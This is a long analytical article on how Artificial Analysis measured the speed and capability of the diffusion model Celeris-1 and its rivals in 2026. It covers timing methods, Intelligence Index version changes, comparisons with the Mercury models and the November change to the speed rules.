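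Block delivery also affects the site's old estimate of end-to-end time. For a 500-token reply, Artificial Analysis added the wait for the first token to 500 divided by the output speed. In the four-block example, the first 500 tokens have arrived after 0.70 seconds, but the formula gives 0.85 seconds with an output speed of 1,667 tokens per second, or 0.78 with 2,222. Both estimates are too high because the formula counts the time spent writing the first block twice, once in the wait for the first token and again in the output time. The old method could therefore overstate both a diffusion model's writing speed and how long its users had to wait.

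Mercury 2 is also a diffusion model. If it also sends text in blocks, the timing method could have given both models an advantage over autoregressive ones without changing which of the two ranked higher.

### Twofold or fivefold?

The difference in what was timed also explains much of why Celeris found a much larger lead over Mercury 2 than Artificial Analysis did. Celeris timed whole replies, including the opening wait. The table takes the typical replies from Celeris's test and calculates how long each model would need to write them at the speeds Artificial Analysis measured in August. The rest of the time Celeris recorded was spent on something other than writing.

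| | Celeris-1 | Mercury 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed after the first piece, August | 2,158 tokens per second | 1,110 tokens per second | 1.9 |
| Typical reply in Celeris's test | 943 tokens | 1,051 tokens | |
| Writing time at the August speed | 0.44 s | 0.95 s | 2.2 |
| Whole reply in Celeris's test | 0.58 s | 3.10 s | 5.3 |
| Remaining time | 0.14 s | 2.15 s | 15 |

On these figures, Celeris-1 generated text about twice as fast, after a wait about a fifteenth as long. Its lead is therefore twofold in a test that excludes the wait and fivefold in one that includes it.

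The calculation shows that the two results are compatible, but it doesn't prove that Celeris waited 2.15 seconds for Mercury 2 to start responding. That would be a long delay for a 1,000-token prompt with reasoning switched off. Mercury 2 may instead have generated text more slowly that day. A one-second wait followed by output at 500 tokens per second would also total 3.10 seconds, and Mercury 2's listed speed had been as low as 655 tokens per second in March.

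Celeris's figure for Mercury 2 has some independent support. Celeris measured 339 tokens per second, and Artificial Analysis listed 338 in early December, when it was also timing whole requests. The match is partly luck, since the later tests used different tasks and a reasoning model that may have been thinking first. Still, the match makes it unlikely that Celeris got its low figure by treating the competitor unfairly.

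Which of the two ratios matters more to a customer depends on the length of the reply. If the remaining times in the table were correct, a 100-token reply would take 0.19 seconds with Celeris-1 and 2.24 with Mercury 2, a twelvefold difference. A 10,000-token reply would take 4.8 and 11.2 seconds, a 2.3-fold difference. The opening wait takes up most of the time for a short reply, and as replies get longer the ratio approaches the twofold difference in writing speed.

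### Faster services outside the model ranking

The August ranking gives each model one speed. Artificial Analysis normally measures it on the developer's own endpoint. When the developer doesn't offer one, as with Meta's Llama models, it uses the median across the companies that host the model. Celeris-1 has a single provider, so its ranked speed is the speed of that provider's endpoint, whereas a popular open model can run much faster or slower on a given endpoint than its ranked speed.

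In August 2025, a year before the Celeris-1 ranking, Cerebras said it was running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on its wafer-sized chips at more than 3,000 tokens per second (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Cerebras charged $0.25 per million input tokens and $0.69 per million output tokens. At the three-to-one mix, that is $0.36 per million tokens, slightly more than Celeris-1 and in the same price band.

Yet gpt-oss-120b was listed at only 358 tokens per second in June 2026, presumably because that figure was a median across many providers. If five companies served a model at 150, 250, 358, 500 and 3,000 tokens per second, the median would be 358, even though customers of the fastest company would get 3,000. The median would not change if that company doubled its speed.

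The Cerebras figure is the company's own claim and is a year old. The model also reasons before it answers, so some of those 3,000 tokens per second are intermediate reasoning. A reply with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 500 of answer would take half a second at that speed, while Celeris-1 would write the 500-token answer in less than a quarter of a second at its August peak. Celeris-1 could therefore have been quicker for direct answers despite its lower speed, though Cerebras would have the advantage for long ones.

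Some services on special chips were slower than Celeris-1. Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras ran at 981 tokens per second, less than half Celeris-1's August speed. Ratios in VentureBeat (2026) imply that the next-fastest cloud provider ran the same model at about 146 tokens per second and the median provider at about 43. Moonshot has its own endpoint for Kimi, so the model ranking would use that endpoint's speed instead of Cerebras's. Speeds differed more between providers of this one model than between most models on the list.

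The Taalas chip, which has Llama 3.1 8B built into it, is about eight times as fast as Celeris-1's record, by Taalas's own figure. Willison (2026) did not post a video of the demo because it would have looked like a still image. According to CNX Software (2026), customers can change the size of the context window and fine-tune the model with small add-ons, but the chip cannot run a different model. For buyers who need only what an 8-billion-weight model from 2024 can do, the chip is much faster than anything in the August ranking.

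Celeris-1 was the fastest model, as served by its own developer, on a list that gives each model one speed. This is a narrower claim than "the fastest AI". Someone choosing a service would also need the provider-level results, and even those leave out hardware that Artificial Analysis does not test.

### Keeping providers honest

Artificial Analysis sends few requests, so a provider could raise its listed speed at almost no cost by running them on an idle server while its paying customers shared a busy one. Artificial Analysis's integrity terms prohibit this. Providers must not identify test traffic by account, network address, wording of requests or any other sign in order to treat it differently. They must not send it to reserved hardware or a priority queue, run it in unusually small batches, or answer it with a different version of the model.

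The terms are undated, so they may not have existed in writing when Celeris-1 topped the ranking. Artificial Analysis says they formalise the approach it has taken since it began testing speed. Its founders described their mystery shopper accounts earlier in 2026, so at least that check predates August.

Under the terms, Artificial Analysis sends identical requests from its main account and from independent accounts, and investigates if the results differ materially. It can then withhold the results, measure again from an ordinary account, remove the provider from the rankings or publicly announce what happened.

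This should catch a provider that gives a known account a large speed advantage. A small advantage is harder to detect because speeds vary so much anyway. Celeris-1's listed speed fell by 26% within weeks without any sign of foul play, and variation of that size could easily hide a 10% advantage unless the testers compared many pairs of requests made at the same time.

Sending identical requests could also leave some cheating undetected. If a provider recognised the prompts themselves, it would speed up both accounts, and their results would agree. The same would happen if a provider favoured all traffic from the data-centre region where the tests run and the independent accounts used that region too. Drawing prompts from a large and varied set makes them harder to recognise. The terms ban both tricks, but the ban's effectiveness depends on how likely a breach is to be discovered.

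Some of the rules rely on providers to report accurately, such as the requirement that they confirm, on request, which version of the model they are running and at what numerical precision. For open models, Artificial Analysis can compare the accuracy of several providers' endpoints and notice if one of them has compressed the model too far. It can't do this for Celeris-1, which has private weights and only one endpoint. A change that made Celeris-1 faster but less accurate would show up only if somebody repeated the accuracy tests.

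There is no public evidence that Celeris gave Artificial Analysis special treatment, and it would not have needed to. The terms allow any feature that is equally available to all customers, including extra capacity that starts automatically when demand rises. A new service with few customers can run everyone's requests in small batches, which gives the tester the same high speed as everyone else. The terms are still met when more customers arrive and the speed falls for all of them.

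## August to October 2026: how capable the fastest model was

Artificial Analysis ranked Celeris-1 first for speed but near the bottom for ability. In early August it scored 12 on the Intelligence Index, while the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63. The tests in the index then changed, and in late October Celeris-1 scored 6, so the lower score does not show that the model got worse. Celeris-1 has no score under the current version of the index.

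### Why the score halved

Artificial Analysis calculates the index as a weighted average of tests, and it replaces tests that the best models have nearly solved. It changed the index several times in the months after Celeris-1 came out.

| Version | In use in 2026 | Main changes | Celeris-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 4.1.1 | June to September | More weight on agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps with tools | 12 |
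| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond removed, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf added | |
| 4.3 to 4.3.2 | September to October | AutomationBench replaced a banking test, and a harder Terminal-Bench replaced the old one | 6 |
| 5.0 and 5.0.1 | Since October | SciCode, long-context reasoning, GDPval and Humanity's Last Exam removed, several harder tests added | None |

The August score comes from either version 4.1 or its patch, 4.1.1. According to the log on its home page, Artificial Analysis evaluated Celeris-1 on 31 July, when 4.1 was current. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to 4.1.1 on 6 August, mainly to use better grading models. Both versions contain the same nine tests, and most scores moved by less than a point, so the difference between them matters little for Celeris-1.

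Mercury 2's score of 33, from February, came from version 4.0. Setting it beside Celeris-1's 12 or 6 would compare results from different exams.

Artificial Analysis (2026) published the test weights for version 4.1 in June. It later published the weights for version 4.3, which also apply to 4.3.2. The table applies both sets to the same Celeris-1 test results to check how much of the model's fall came from the new tests.

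| Test | Result | Weight in 4.1 | Points | Weight in 4.3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 63% | 6% | 3.8 | | |
| Long-context reasoning | 38% | 6% | 2.3 | 5% | 1.9 |
| SciCode | 22% | 8% | 1.8 | 10% | 2.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7% | 12% | 0.8 | 10% | 0.7 |
| GDP.pdf | 1% | | | 10% | 0.1 |
| GDPval | 0% | 20% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0% | | | 30% | 0 |
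| Total for these tests | | 52% | 8.7 | 75% | 4.9 |

The model did not change, but these tests contribute 3.8 points less under the later version. Almost all of the drop comes from the removal of GPQA Diamond, which had supplied nearly a third of the August score with only 6% of the weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it on 4 September because the best models had saturated it.

The score fell by 6.0 points in total, from 12.3 in BenchLM's copy of the August score to an unrounded 6.3 later. Tests missing from the table account for 2.2 of those points. A drop of that size is consistent with the model scoring roughly 8% on the old banking and terminal tests and zero on their harder replacements. This reconstruction is approximate because Artificial Analysis also corrected the grading of SciCode and the long-context test in September.

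Other models' scores fell too. Claude Opus 5 went from 63 under version 4.1.1 to 51 under 4.3, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro went from 42 under 4.1 to 26 under 4.3. The harder tests lowered weaker models' scores by a larger proportion. Celeris may have changed its model during these months, but there is no evidence of that in the scores.

Celeris-1's missing score under version 5.0.1 isn't a bad sign in itself. In November, Artificial Analysis's page for Celeris had no results for the model on several of the nine tests, including new ones for software engineering and for scientific work in a terminal. Many other models are in the same position. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language models, notes that a model can have a score under 4.3.2 and none under 5.0.

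Celeris-1's known results would contribute less than one point to a version 5.0 score. It failed every Terminal-Bench task, so it would be unlikely to gain much from the new terminal and software tests. A total of around 2 seems plausible, which would put it level with the lowest-scoring model on the site's leaderboard in late October.

### Exam questions and long tasks

Opper's profile of Celeris-1 lists the individual results and describes them as the index and the evaluations behind it, so most of them can be traced to Artificial Analysis. Opper's total of 6.3 agrees with the 6 that Artificial Analysis published.

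| Test | What the model has to do | Celeris-1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer questions on many subjects, each with ten options | 78% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options | 63% |
| AA-LCR (long-context reasoning) | Answer questions that draw on about 100,000 tokens of documents | 38% |
| SciCode | Write Python code for the steps of a scientific calculation | 22% |
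| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very difficult academic questions | 7% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents and meet every marking criterion | 1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands into a computer | 0% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office workflows across several simulated business apps | 0% |

The origin of the 78% MMLU-Pro figure is less certain, because Artificial Analysis removed that test from the index in January and no longer actively reports it. The figure is slightly above the 75.9% Celeris measured itself, so the company does not seem to have exaggerated its score.

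Guessing would give 10% on MMLU-Pro and 25% on GPQA Diamond, so Celeris-1's scores clearly reflect substantial knowledge. But 63% is a modest score on a test that is now too easy for the best models. NVIDIA reports 73.2% for DiffusionGemma, though possibly under different conditions.

Celeris-1 scored at or near zero on long tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and each model attempts every one three times. A single success in those 198 attempts would be 0.5%, so Celeris-1 probably had none. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1%. AutomationBench gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, unless the model breaks one of the task's rules. Celeris-1 still scored 0% on it, compared with 68.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

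AA-Briefcase tests models on tasks from business projects lasting several weeks and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess. The scale is set so that GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a rating of 1,000, and Celeris-1's rating is 152. By the usual Elo formula, Celeris-1 would win fewer than one in a hundred comparisons with GPT-5.5. The index counts any rating below 500 as zero, so Celeris-1 gets a zero for this test.

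The model's ability to answer most exam questions correctly but complete none of these jobs may be partly because errors compound over many steps. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, with no chance to recover, it finishes the job about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it would finish 36% of the time.

Celeris-1 has no reasoning setting, which probably also lowers its score. In late October, GPT-6 Luna scored 9 on version 5.0 with reasoning switched off and 28 with reasoning at its maximum setting.

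Celeris-1 scored 1% on GDP.pdf, where a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. The test has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. A model that met each criterion 70% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 1% of the tasks. Criteria for the same document tend to fail together, so Celeris-1 probably met fewer than 70% of the criteria, but it could still have met far more than 1%.

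Celeris-1's index score also implies that when the model could not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one at least two-thirds of the time instead of declining. The results in the first table account for all but about 1.4 of its 6.3 points. The rest came from a physics test and AA-Omniscience, which checks factual knowledge and whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Avoiding false answers carries 5% of the index's weight, so even if all 1.4 points came from there, Celeris-1 would have declined in only about 28% of such cases. The two-thirds figure allows for rounding.

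### Speed and ability side by side

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* from late October lists speed next to the version 5.0 index. The selection below includes the four fastest models named in its summary and four slower ones. The site still measured speed from the first token onward, but the last column also includes the wait before that token and any reasoning.

| Model | Index 5.0 | Tokens per second | Time for a 500-token answer |
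|---|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1 | No score | 1,663 | 0.84 s |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 18 | 681 | 5.98 s |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 12 | 439 | 8.04 s |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 14 | 439 | 6.48 s |
| Beam 1.0 | 18 | 295 | 9.14 s |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum reasoning | 36 | 234 | 328.83 s |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, no reasoning | 30 | 91 | 6.46 s |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high reasoning | 59 | 83 | 109.60 s |

Celeris-1 wrote text 2.4 times as fast as K2 Horizon, but it delivered a complete answer in one-seventh of the time because K2 Horizon reasons before answering. Celeris-1 is the only model in the table fast enough for someone who needs a reply within a second.

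A customer who can wait six and a half seconds has much more capable models to choose from. GPT-6.1 Terra, which wrote at about an eighteenth of Celeris-1's speed, scored 30 without reasoning, so a model can be capable even when it answers directly.

Version 4.3.2 is the latest with a score for Celeris-1. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 26 when it was released in mid-October, while that version was current, and Artificial Analysis still gave Celeris-1 a 6 under the same version later that month. At the speeds in the table, Celeris-1 was nearly four times as fast as the Nvidia model but scored less than a quarter as high.

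More capable models have since become faster. In early December, LLMBase listed Meta's Muse Ember, released in November, with a score of 36 and a speed of 336 tokens per second, compared with 743 for Celeris-1 under the newer timing rules. Diffusion models are also not necessarily less capable. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 runs at over 1,000 tokens per second and presents it as better than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

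### When speed can buy quality

A fast model can make more attempts in the same time, but the index doesn't reflect this because it generally measures the average success of single attempts.

Take a task that Celeris-1 gets right with probability 0.6, and suppose that a program can check the answer perfectly. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the chance of at least one correct answer is

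1 − (1 − 0.6)³ = 0.936

Celeris-1 takes 0.84 seconds to produce a 500-token answer, so three attempts in a row take 2.5 seconds, plus the time to check them. Three attempts sent at the same time take little longer than one. GPT-6.1 Terra needs 6.46 seconds for a single answer. In that time, Celeris-1 could make seven attempts in a row, and at least one would be right 99.8% of the time.

Everything depends on the checker and on the attempts being independent.

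| Three attempts, each right 60% of the time on average | Final answer right |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, perfect checker | 93.6% |
| Independent attempts, but the checker accepts one wrong answer in five | 85.3% |
| Perfect checker, half the tasks easy (90% per attempt) and half hard (30%) | 82.8% |
| Yes-or-no question, no checker, majority vote | 64.8% |
| The same answer every time | 60.0% |

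The third row is probably closest to ordinary use. If a model fails a task once, the task is more likely to be a hard one, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the overall average suggests. Voting without a checker can even reduce accuracy. If the model is right only 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of three answers is right 35.2% of the time.

The case in the last row can happen by accident. At temperature 0, the model chooses tokens without randomness, so three identical requests may produce three identical answers, and the developer pays three times for one attempt. Small rounding differences on a busy server sometimes change the text, but they are not a reliable way to correct a mistake.

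Raising the temperature or rewording the prompt makes the attempts more varied, but either can make each attempt less likely to be right. In a diffusion model, random choices made in the same pass may also conflict with each other.

Programs can check some work well, for example by running tests on code or confirming that an invoice's items add up to its total. Checking whether a summary has left out something important is much harder to automate. A second language model can do the checking, but it adds time and can make mistakes of its own.

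Retrying does not help with a task that the model never gets right. Even if Celeris-1's true success rate on Terminal-Bench were 1%, it would need 69 independent attempts for an even chance of one success, and each attempt is a long series of commands.

### Which jobs the results support

Celeris-1 is best suited to short, self-contained jobs in which a wrong answer does little harm or is easy to catch. Examples include routing, where the model decides which department or larger model should handle a request; extraction, where it copies names, dates or amounts from a short text into a form; and query rewriting, where it turns a user's question into better search terms. These jobs require a fair understanding of language but few steps. According to Artificial Analysis, Celeris-1 can also answer in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read, and call outside tools.

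But this is an inference from the exam results, because none of the independent tests listed for Celeris-1 measures routing, query rewriting or extraction from short texts. The closest are GDP.pdf and the long-context test, which are much harder than copying a date from an email. JSON output is easy for a program to read, but it can still contain a wrong value.

The model's tendency to answer when it lacks the information also matters for extraction, because it should leave the due date field blank if an invoice has no due date. AA-Omniscience tests facts from memory, so its result may not apply to a document the model can see, but a buyer has good reason to include some incomplete invoices in a trial.

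Such a trial on a thousand of a company's own messages, at 1,000 tokens each, would cost 20 cents in input at Celeris's listed price, plus a little for the answers. Having someone label the correct answers first would cost more.

The results do not support using Celeris-1 as an unsupervised agent for coding, office workflows or multi-step research. It could still do small jobs inside a system that a stronger model directs, such as sorting search results before the stronger model reads them. The results are also a reason not to use it for factual questions without a source to check, or for analysis of long documents, where it got 38% of the answers right.

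## September to December 2026: new rivals, new rules and a lower figure

In early December, Celeris-1 was still first on a list of the fastest models, but its measured speed had dropped to 743 tokens per second, about a third of its August figure. More than half of the drop came in November, after Artificial Analysis changed how it measures speed. By then Inception had released two new diffusion models, and a research group had found a way to add diffusion to an ordinary model without changing its output.

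### Mercury 2.5

Inception released Mercury 2.5 on 8 September. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* gives a speed of 1,107 tokens per second on Nvidia chips and claims a 40% increase in intelligence over Mercury 2.

Artificial Analysis tested both models. These readings all use the old rules, which left out the wait before the first token.

| Date | Mercury 2.5 | Mercury 2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
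| 8 September | 1,107 | | Inception's own claim |
| 29 September | 746 | 794 | Artificial Analysis |
| 25 October | 728 | 455 | Artificial Analysis |
| 4 November | 1,178 | | Artificial Analysis |

For the first two months, customers could expect about two-thirds of the advertised speed. In November, the measured speed was above the advertised one. Inception had launched Mercury 3 in the meantime, so some customers may have moved to it and left more capacity for those who stayed, but the company has not said so.

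The claimed gain in intelligence has less support. Mercury 2.5 scored 12 on the Intelligence Index in both September and October, while Mercury 2 scored 14 in September and 11 in October. Inception may have based its claim of a 40% gain on other tests.

On 4 November, Celeris-1 generated 1,581 tokens per second, 34% more than Mercury 2.5. Its lead was much larger in the time taken to deliver a complete answer. Celeris-1 delivered 500 tokens in 0.90 seconds, while Mercury 2.5 took 4.05 seconds, including 3.62 seconds for the initial wait and reasoning.

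### Mercury 3

Mercury 3 followed on 19 October. Inception gives its speed as 1,068 tokens per second and says it has more than 40 times as many weights as the first Mercury. It can handle a million tokens in one request, nearly eight times as many as Celeris-1. Its list prices are the same as Celeris-1's, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, but Inception charged half that at launch.

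The 40-fold growth refers to Mercury 3's total weights. If the model is a mixture of experts, like DiffusionGemma, the number of weights it uses for each token may have grown much less, which would help explain why it did not slow down. Newer chips could also be part of the explanation, since the first Mercury's speeds came from H100s and Inception now specifies only "NVIDIA GPUs". Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, reports that the company would not disclose the model's size, and suspects that the number is small enough to make Mercury 3 look weaker than it is.

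Inception also told Hiner that it had used groups of Mercury 3 agents to make the model faster, and that they added 16% to the speed its engineers had reached. If the 1,068 includes that gain, the model would run at about 920 without it.

According to Inception, Mercury 3 beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of tests while running four to eight times as fast. The speed ratio is plausible. On 4 November Artificial Analysis listed Haiku 5.5 at 156 to 235 tokens per second and Luna at 110 to 127, depending on how much each model reasoned. A model running at 1,068 tokens per second would be 4.5 to 7 times as fast as Haiku and 8 to 10 times as fast as Luna.

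But the 1,068 figure still comes only from Inception. The day after the launch, Constantin (2026) noted in *Inception's Mercury 3* that no outside group had published a test. In early December, Artificial Analysis still listed only two Inception models, Mercury 2 and Mercury 2.5.

The closest thing to outside evidence comes from customers quoted in Inception's announcement. TinyFish, which builds web-browsing agents, ran Mercury 3 on 50 navigation tasks on live websites. The model completed half of them, which TinyFish describes as significantly more than GPT-6.1 Sol completed. With only 50 tasks, chance could move that result by 14 percentage points either way. Octen, a search company, reported median times of 0.9 seconds for Mercury 3 to generate an answer and 2.2 seconds for the whole response. These are real uses of the model, but Inception chose which ones to publish.

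### Uno: diffusion as an attachment

Subham Sahoo, who led the work on MDLM, took a different approach with Chen and colleagues in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026). They leave an ordinary autoregressive model unchanged and add a small set of weights that draft several tokens at once by diffusion. They call the resulting models Uno.

The extra weights are LoRA adapters. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product the program adds to one of the model's existing weight matrices. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter made of two 4,096 by 16 matrices contains 131,072, less than 1% as many.

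Uno generates text much as speculative decoding does, except that one model both proposes and checks tokens. The program adds a block of random tokens after the text so far and switches on the adapters, and the model proposes a token for every position in the block at once. The program then switches the adapters off, and the original model checks the proposals as in speculative decoding, which preserves its probabilities and removes any clashes.

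Sahoo and colleagues freeze the original weights, so the model keeps what it has learned, and train the adapters to predict in one step what the model would write token by token. Part of the loss measures how far the adapters' probabilities are from the original model's. Another part, labelled TV, encourages drafts in which more tokens pass the check before one fails.

TV normally stands for total variation, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities. In the earlier example with drinks, the drafter and the large model differed by 20 percentage points on tea, 20 on coffee and none on milk. The total variation is therefore 20%, which is how often the program rejected the drafter's word. Lowering this number directly raises the share of tokens the program can keep. Sahoo and colleagues got their largest speed-ups by training on this part alone, although starting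 with both parts made training converge sooner.

Sahoo and colleagues report speeds up to three times those of the base model, and up to twice at the largest batch the base model can run. The large-batch result matters because ordinary diffusion models lose their advantage in large batches. They argue that testing one request at a time can exaggerate the speed-up customers will see on a busy server.

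The paper also reports that an Uno model with 8 billion weights beat both the 26-billion-weight DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 on every test of tool use, coding and long-context reasoning it includes. This result is weaker than it sounds because Uno's answers follow the same distribution as its base model's, so the scores reflect the quality of the base model rather than how well diffusion works. Also, DiffusionGemma uses only 3.8 billion of its weights for each token, fewer than half as many as Uno, and Inception replaced Mercury 2 the same month.

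The best baseline for the speed claim is the same kind of model with speculative decoding, which customers can already use without losing quality. Sahoo and colleagues made this comparison, and Uno produced more tokens in total than EAGLE-3 and DFlash at every batch size they tried. DFlash's paper reported a 6.1-fold speed-up, twice Uno's maximum, but it measured a different model on a set of mathematics problems, so the two results do not conflict.

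*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, explains why its developers chose Uno. Uno's adapters share the main model's weights and key-value cache, so they need less memory than a separate drafter, and training them takes a fraction of the computation that DFlash needs. Developers can train the adapters once, use them to speed up later reinforcement learning, and keep them for the finished model. The Institute of Foundation Models produced both K2 Horizon and most of the Uno paper, so this is not an independent endorsement.

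Uno would not take the speed record by itself. Even a threefold gain would only bring a model that writes 150 tokens per second to 450. But a developer could use Uno to speed up a model much more capable than Celeris-1 without reducing its capability.

### The rules of 3 November

Artificial Analysis introduced version 3.0.0 of its speed test on 3 November. It replaced nearly every part of the calculation behind the August ranking.

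| | Old headline figure | Since 3 November |
|---|---|---|
| Time counted | After the first piece of the reply | The whole request |
| Workload | One prompt of about 10,000 tokens | The average of several workloads |
| Load | One request at a time | Several requests at once |
| Token count | The same tokenizer for every model | The count each provider reports |
| Failures caused by the provider | Not scored as zero | Scored as a speed of zero |
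| Frequency | Every 3 hours | Every 6 hours |
| Published figure | Median over 72 hours | Average over five days |

Three of the workloads are single prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. The fourth is a multi-turn task in which the model calls tools and uses their results. For that task, Artificial Analysis divides the output tokens by the time the provider took to answer, excluding the time the tools took. Each workload counts equally.

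The new figure is closer to what a developer would experience. It also removes the uncertainty about diffusion models that send text in blocks, because the size of the first block no longer affects the result. But it combines very different kinds of work into one number. A model that runs at 1,000, 800 and 400 tokens per second on the three single prompts and 700 on the task with tools would have a headline speed of 725.

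The averages can also cover different workloads, because Artificial Analysis leaves out any workload whose prompt is too long for the model. In the example, a model that could not accept the longest prompt would drop the 400 and average 833, so its inability to handle that prompt would raise its score. Celeris-1 can take 131,000 tokens, so the longest prompt should fit.

### From 1,521 to 720

The readings for Celeris-1 from September onward fall into two groups.

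| Date | Tokens per second | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 1,412 | Old | Artificial Analysis |
| 20 October | 1,533 | Old | Artificial Analysis |
| 27 October | 1,521 | Old | Artificial Analysis' *Celeris-1 APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* |
| 4 November | 1,581 | Apparently old | Artificial Analysis |
| 29 November | 720 | New | Artificial Analysis |
| 6 December | 743 | New | Copied by LLMBase |

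The 4 November reading came a day after the change but still fits the old method. It gives 0.90 seconds for a 500-token answer, which is what the old formula produces from a 0.58-second wait and 1,581 tokens per second. Under the new definition, 500 tokens in 0.90 seconds would be about 556 tokens per second.

When the rules changed, Celeris-1 was therefore running slightly faster than it had in October, and these readings show no sign that it had begun to slow down.

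### How much the opening wait explains

For a reply of n tokens, with an opening wait of w seconds and a speed of s tokens per second after that,

whole-request speed = n ÷ (w + n ÷ s)

On 27 October, Celeris-1 had a wait of 0.56 seconds and a speed of 1,521. The table shows what that speed would have been if timing had started when the tester sent the request.

| Length of reply | Total time | Speed over the whole request | Fall from 1,521 |
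|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.63 s | about 160 | 89% |
| 500 tokens | 0.89 s | about 560 | 63% |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.22 s | about 820 | 46% |
| 2,000 tokens | 1.87 s | about 1,070 | 30% |
| 5,000 tokens | 3.85 s | about 1,300 | 15% |

The reading of 720 lies between the results for 500 and 1,000 tokens, and matches a reply of about 770 tokens. If replies in the test were about that long, the new timing method could explain the entire fall without any drop in Celeris-1's writing speed. Even at its August speed, the model would have scored less than 1,000 on a 1,000-token reply under the new method.

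The same wait would lower the speed of a model that writes 100 tokens per second by only 5% on a 1,000-token reply.

Comparing the leaderboard of 4 November with LLMBase's copy of 6 December gives a similar pattern.

| Model | 4 November | 6 December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 743 | −53% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 428 | 314 | −27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 402 | 333 | −17% |
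| Beam 1.0 | 351 | 347 | −1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum reasoning | 235 | 254 | +8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 111 | 149 | +34% |

Celeris-1 lost the most. Models that reason at length write many more tokens per request, so the opening wait is a smaller part of their total time. The new count also includes reasoning tokens, even when the provider hides them. The services also changed that month. K2 Horizon 375B, which had measured 681 tokens per second in late October, went from 123 to 306 between the same two dates.

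### Why an exact split is impossible

Artificial Analysis made all the changes at once, and some of them could have pushed the figure up while others pushed it down.

The tasks with tools probably lowered the figure. An agent's turn is often just a short instruction to a tool, and each turn begins with a wait. At 100 tokens per turn, the formula gives Celeris-1 only about 160 tokens per second, although the model may start sooner when it has already processed most of the prompt.

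The 100,000-token prompts and the heavier load probably lengthened the wait before the first answer token. Artificial Analysis listed that wait as 0.73 seconds alongside the 720 figure, up from 0.56 in October. If the model still generated text at its old speed after the longer wait, a reply would have to be about 1,000 tokens long to average 720 tokens per second, wait included. Simultaneous requests can also slow generation, since each gets a smaller share of the chip.

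The change in token counting could have raised or lowered the measured speed, depending on whether Celeris's tokenizer splits text into fewer or more tokens than the common one.

Failed requests probably had little effect on the measured speed. Artificial Analysis' *Celeris-1 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists an error rate of 1.9% on 2 December. The site takes the median of the requests in each run, so a single failure usually has no effect, and the median drops to zero only if more than half of the requests fail. At that error rate, this could happen in at most about 4% of runs, unless the failures were concentrated in one workload.

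Because the figure is now an average instead of a median, short disruptions affect it. A run every six hours gives about 20 runs in five days. If a service ran at 800 in 19 of them and at 200 in the other, the median would still be 800, but the average would be 770.

### The missing Mercury models

LLMBase's list of 6 December puts Reflection's Beam 1.0 second, at 347 tokens per second. That would again make Celeris-1 more than twice as fast as the runner-up, as it was in August. But the list, which shows the 100 fastest models, includes none from Inception, whose Mercury 2.5 had been the closest rival a month earlier.

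Mercury 3 is missing because Artificial Analysis, LLMBase's source, does not list it. Artificial Analysis does cover the other two models. It was still testing Mercury 2.5 in early December and reported a wait of 2.09 seconds for its first answer token. In late November, it measured the older Mercury 2 at 338 tokens per second under the new rules, fast enough for third place on LLMBase's list. Artificial Analysis marks Mercury 2 as deprecated and tests it less often, and LLMBase may leave out deprecated models, but Mercury 2.5 is not marked as deprecated. Most likely, LLMBase's copy of the data is incomplete.

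Mercury 2.5's speed under the new rules can be estimated from Mercury 2, which fell 26%, from 455 under the old rules in late October to 338 under the new ones. The same fall would take Mercury 2.5 from its October reading of 728 to about 540, or from its November reading of 1,178 to about 875. These estimates are rough, since Mercury 2's service may also have changed. Celeris-1's 743 lies between them, so LLMBase's list is not enough to determine which of the two diffusion models was faster in December. Celeris-1 was well ahead of every autoregressive model on the list.

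### Time per task

By 23 November, the Artificial Analysis leaderboard no longer used output speed as its main measure of how fast a model is. It used time per task, the average number of minutes a model spends on a task from the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines it as

time per task = output tokens per task ÷ whole-request output speed

The site had published an earlier version in October that left out the opening wait. Both versions account for how much a model writes, which output speed does not measure. A model that writes 100 tokens per second and needs 5,000 tokens finishes in 50 seconds. One that writes five times as fast but needs 40,000 tokens takes 80 seconds.

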